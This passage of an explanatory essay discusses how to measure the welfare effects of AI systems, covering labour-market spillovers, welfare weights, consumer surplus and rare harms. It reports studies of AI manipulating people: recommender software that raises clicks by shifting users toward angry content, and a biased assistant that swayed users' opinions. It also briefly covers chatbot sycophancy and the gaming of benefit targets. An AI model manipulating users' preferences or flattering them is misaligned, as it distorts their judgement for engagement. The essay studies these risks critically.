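The number of jobs may not stay fixed either. Employers might hire more people if a tool helped them recognise good applicants, or fewer if it made every application look alike. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before chatbots were common, writing a much more tailored application improved a worker's chances as much as cutting their price by $26. Able workers put more effort into applications, so employers could use tailoring as a sign of ability until AI could tailor an application in seconds.

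Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written applications. The most able fifth of workers got jobs 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time writing.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies Freelancer.com's introduction of its own AI writing tool in 2023. Workers with access got about 5% more replies from employers, though this estimate is fragile. The link between tailoring an application and getting a reply weakened by 52%, and employers paid more attention to workers' past reviews, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started. Total hiring and wages did not measurably change. This resembles the invented example, in which some users gain but the number of jobs stays the same, although eight months of data may be too little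 to show the full effect.

Spillovers can also help people. In the bargaining games described in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), some players could let an AI system negotiate for them. Players in those games who never used it were 21.6% better off than players in games without AI, and did better on average than the players who used it. Comparing users with non-users in the same game would have made a helpful tool look harmful. *The Effect of Network Adoption Subsidies* (2020) reports that when Rwanda subsidised mobile phones, people who didn't receive the subsidy got 23% to 63% of the benefit to consumers, because they could call more people.

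Sometimes an AI system may have no spillover effects on people who don't use it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a trial of a health chatbot in which researchers found no effect on patients who had no access to it but whose doctors saw patients who did.

### Whose gains count for how much

Now suppose researchers have measured every effect of an AI system, including spillovers. Ninety people each gain 10 and ten people each lose 60. The net effect is

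90 × 10 − 10 × 60 = +300.

If losses count double, the net benefit is 900 − 1,200 = −300. It becomes negative once a loss counts more than 1.5 times as much as a gain. Two people who weigh losses differently could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the system is beneficial.

Economists multiply each person's gain or loss by one of these multipliers, called a welfare weight, and add up the results. A common reason for unequal weights is that a pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If weights are inversely proportional to income, the system in the example does net harm when the losers earn less than two-thirds of what the winners earn. The UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending suggests a somewhat steeper rule, which gives a person on half the income about 2.5 times the weight.

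The winners could settle the disagreement by compensating the losers. If each of the 90 winners paid 7, the ten losers would receive 63 each, and all 100 people would end up 3 better off, so the system would be beneficial whatever the weights. This works only if the winners actually pay, so a company can't claim the result just because its users could pay.

If the losers are not compensated, the best remedy is to publish each group's gains and losses, along with the weight on the losses at which the verdict changes. Readers can then see that the system passes if losers count 1.2 times as much as winners but fails if they count double. Breakdowns by group also show who gains. In the health chatbot trial, the chatbot's users were disproportionately young, male and employed, so an average would hide that the benefits went mainly to people who were already better off.

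Some people think that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no measure of social benefit can work. Arrow's theorem is narrower. It concerns rules that combine each person's ranking of the options into one ranking for society. With three or more options, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
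- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose a town can put medical chatbots in all its clinics, use them only at night, or ban them. Three equally large groups rank the options as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
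| 1 | All clinics | Night only | Ban |
| 2 | Night only | Ban | All clinics |
| 3 | Ban | All clinics | Night only |

Two of the three groups prefer all clinics to night only, two prefer night only to a ban, and two prefer a ban to all clinics, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking.

There are several ways to avoid Arrow's result. The cycle arises because the third group prefers both extremes to the compromise. If every group had a favourite amount of chatbot use and liked options less the further they were from that amount, majority voting would give a consistent ranking. The rules covered by Arrow's theorem also ignore how much people gain or lose, so the theorem doesn't rule out a sum with welfare weights, which uses that information. But someone still has to compare one person's gain with another's and choose the weights, and the theorem provides no method for doing so.

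### What chatbots are worth to their users

Economists often add up how much money people think something is worth instead of choosing weights, but this in effect gives every dollar the same weight. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for a product and its price. It can be large for chatbots because most people use them for free.

To estimate it, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

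share who accept $p = 1 ÷ (1 + (m/p)^β).

Here m is the median, the amount that half of users would accept, and β controls how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. The median was about $11. The average was $124.50, which the researchers multiplied by the number of users and the months in a year:

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion.

Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the consumer surplus from AI at $97 billion for 2024, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that it had reached $183 billion by July 2026. All of the increase since March came from additional users, because the average user's valuation had fallen slightly.

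These figures are evidence that many people value chatbots much more than companies' revenues suggest. But the average is far above the median because a minority of users value the tools very highly. About 12% refused even $500, and counting them at $500 each accounts for $60 of the average, or nearly half. The true average could be higher, since some of them might have wanted much more, or lower, since the offers were hypothetical and people may answer differently when real money is at stake.

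Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate isn't a full account of welfare. It leaves out companies' profits, harms such as addiction or lost expertise, and effects on people who don't use the tools. Including the effects on non-users can change the answer completely.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, demonstrated this with social media. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and how much they would pay or need if everyone taking part at their university left too. Some students' choices had real financial consequences. The averages come from the policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026):

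| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same amount with non-users included | $43 | $9 |

By the usual measure, TikTok was worth $55 to each user. But the average user would have paid to get rid of it altogether, because many students used it mainly to avoid missing out. The study covered only students and found no such effect for a maps app.

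AI tools may fall between the two. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for an AI subscription. Parents would pay $1.83 more for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of their child's peers who used AI, according to Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits*. Parents who read about possible harms were more likely to support banning AI in schools but offered just as much for a subscription. A parent who pays so that her child won't fall behind adds to the consumer surplus even if she would prefer that no child used AI for homework.

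Researchers could address this by asking chatbot users and non-users how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone around them to give up chatbots too. For a student, this group might be everyone in the same class. The group would be much harder to define for someone who uses a chatbot at work and competes with people worldwide.

### When the system changes what people want

Surveys of what people want can also mislead if the product has changed their wants. Stuart Russell's example in *Human Compatible* is software that chooses social media posts to maximize clicks. It can do this by learning what a person likes, but also by making her easier to predict. Russell thinks this may push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are more predictable.

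Suppose a user clicks on 30% of ordinary news posts and 10% of angry ones. If the software shows her 100 angry posts, she develops a taste for them and clicks on 60% from then on. 1,000 ordinary posts would get 300 clicks, while 1,000 angry posts would get 100 × 0.1 + 900 × 0.6 = 550. Software trained to maximise clicks over the whole period would therefore show her the angry posts. Afterwards she might say that she loves her feed, although she would have hated it at the start.

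*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which Russell co-wrote, proposes that designers predict how a recommender system will change users' preferences before they release it, and compare this with how those preferences would have changed without it. They could then train the system to avoid larger changes. The predictions worked in simulations. It is harder to know how real people's preferences would have changed without the system, because most people already use feeds that influence them.

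Experiments with real feeds give mixed results. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported that giving Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on political polarisation. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment on X that changed how many posts people saw that were hostile to the other party. After ten days, people's feelings towards that party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. Feeds can therefore change attitudes a little, at least in the short term, but neither experiment tested whether software gets clicks by making people more predictable.

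Chatbots can influence people too. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people used an AI assistant that favoured one side to write about whether social media is good for society. Their opinions afterwards leaned towards that side. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that current chatbots don't flatter people or agree with them enough to polarise their choices. The users' ratings also suggested that companies already provide about as much flattery as people want.

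Access to AI can affect judgement as well as preferences. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could ask an AI system almost stopped admitting they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for being right. This makes benefits harder to measure, because many surveys rely on users to judge how much AI has helped them.

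If a system changes what someone wants, researchers have to decide which of her preferences to judge it by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), another paper Russell co-wrote, compares eight ways of choosing. Using only her original preferences would count a music app as failing if it taught her to love opera, while using only her later ones would reward a system for making her easy to please. Each of the eight either allows influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that it prevents useful help.

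Philosophers have suggested looking at how a preference arose. Jon Elster argued that satisfying a preference is weak evidence of wellbeing if the person formed it by adjusting to what they couldn't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Harry Frankfurt emphasised what people want to want. A smoker may crave a cigarette but wish she didn't, and a person might feel the same about her feed. Richard Pettigrew suggests giving some weight to a person's past, present and future preferences, which again raises the problem of choosing weights, this time for one person's preferences at different times.

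To test whether a system's influence benefits its users, researchers could ask people before they start using it which changes they would welcome, then later explain how it had influenced them and ask whether they were glad. A change that people said they would welcome and were later glad of is a good candidate for a benefit. If the answers conflict, researchers should report both and also look at outcomes that depend less on opinion, such as sleep or exam results.

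### Untested uses and rare harms

A trial can show that a chatbot helps people draft letters, but the same chatbot also gives advice about medicines, debts and divorces. Even if researchers tested it on 50 common uses, they couldn't assume the average result held for the rest. People keep finding new uses, and the least common ones may carry the greatest risks.

Using AI for one task can also lead people to use it for others. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people benefit from using AI for "busy-work" but form a habit and start using it for "poetry", where it does harm. The overall effect can be negative even though a trial of busy-work would correctly show a gain. The model does not measure what is happening in practice, but it shows why adding up the results of separate trials can give the wrong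 total.

Severe harms may be too rare for any trial to detect. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users would have about a 90% chance of including no cases. Among the 115 million American users in the Stanford estimate, there would be about 1,150 cases.

Medicine deals with this problem by continuing to monitor products after approval. In 1998 the United States approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with one of about 4,600 infants who did not receive it, a difference that could have been due to chance. Within a year, doctors' reports to a national monitoring system revealed a real risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. The risk was later estimated at roughly one case per 10,000 infants. The makers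 of the next two vaccines against the virus each ran trials with more than 60,000 infants.

Similar monitoring would work best for chatbot harms that are easy to recognise, such as a poisoning after bad advice about medicines. It would work less well for loneliness or lost skills, which have many causes and no clear starting date. To study those harms, researchers would need to follow comparable people who don't use chatbots, and such people are becoming harder to find.

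### Paying companies for benefits

A government that found a good measure of benefit might want to reward companies that scored well on it. Such rewards would give them a reason to raise their scores in ways that help nobody.

A badly chosen target can reward useless work even when everyone is honest. In the French programme, the government paid agencies up to €2,100 per graduate for enrolling them, finding them a job that would last at least six months, and keeping them in it. An agency could earn the full amount by placing and keeping a graduate in a job that would otherwise have gone to another graduate.

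Targets can also lead people to manipulate the figures. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied an American job-training programme that rewarded centres for the share of trainees in work when their training officially ended. Managers timed the official end dates to meet their targets, which made the training less effective.

Consumer surplus would be a particularly risky target for AI companies. A company could make people demand more money to give up its chatbot by improving the chatbot, but also by making it hard to move their past conversations to a competitor. A student who had forgotten how to write an essay without help would demand more than one who could still write well, so her dependence would count as a benefit.

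A government could reduce gaming by having outsiders collect the data, keeping some of the measures secret until afterwards, and including non-users. It could also pay for results across a whole area. If French agencies had been paid according to total graduate employment in their area, they would have gained nothing by moving jobs from one local graduate to another. But they would have lost money whenever a local factory closed, so the government would have had to compare similar areas. Measures that are used only for research on a system, and not to decide what its maker is paid, are probably the safest.

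### Combining the remedies

Suppose a national employment service wants to offer jobseekers an AI tool for writing applications. It could release the tool in stages, giving it to none of the jobseekers in some randomly chosen towns, half in others and all in the rest. Researchers would then count how many jobseekers found work in each town, including those without the tool. They should wait at least a year, because the French graduates' advantage had disappeared by then.

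Staged release has limits as a way to measure the tool's effects. Jobseekers in the towns without the tool could still use an ordinary chatbot, so the trial would measure only what the official tool added. Jobseekers in different towns compete for the same remote jobs, so the tool could also affect people in towns that don't have it. The trial's reliability depends more on the number of towns than on the number of jobseekers, since one factory closure can affect everyone in a town. Once every town has the tool, researchers lose their comparison, so the service has to choose between learning about long-term effects and giving everyone access sooner.

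Usage data would help researchers interpret the results. Cui and colleagues could see which applications involved AI because Freelancer.com gave them its records, and the company reviewed their draft only to protect confidential information. But Freelancer.com cooperated voluntarily, and most AI companies publish little about how their products are used. If independent researchers had a legal right to such data, with protection for users' privacy, companies couldn't provide it only for studies they expected to like.

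The people affected should help decide what to measure and how to weigh it, preferably before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, the employment service could choose whichever weight made its tool look good. Non-users should be included, since students who didn't use TikTok were willing to pay even more to get rid of it than students who did. Participants won't all agree. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the most common request was for truthfulness, but only 49% of respondents made it, and 18% objected to AI that influences people's opinions. A panel can still make the choice of weights open and fair, even if it can't prove that the weights are correct.

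Together, these remedies could support claims like the following:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Over two years, the tool raised total employment in these towns | Staged release with different shares of users | Effects in other towns and of later versions |
| The tool did not reduce employment among people without it | The same trial, with results for non-users | Losses outside the towns |
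| A specific injury affected fewer than one in 10,000 extra users | Long-term monitoring with a comparison group | Rarer injuries and harms nobody recorded |
| The measured gains outweighed the losses unless losses counted more than 1.5 times as much | Results for each group and weights chosen in advance | Effects nobody measured |

The employment service could use these findings to decide whether to keep paying for the tool. If the developer replaced the model behind it, the service could keep a few towns on the old version for a while to check whether the results still held.
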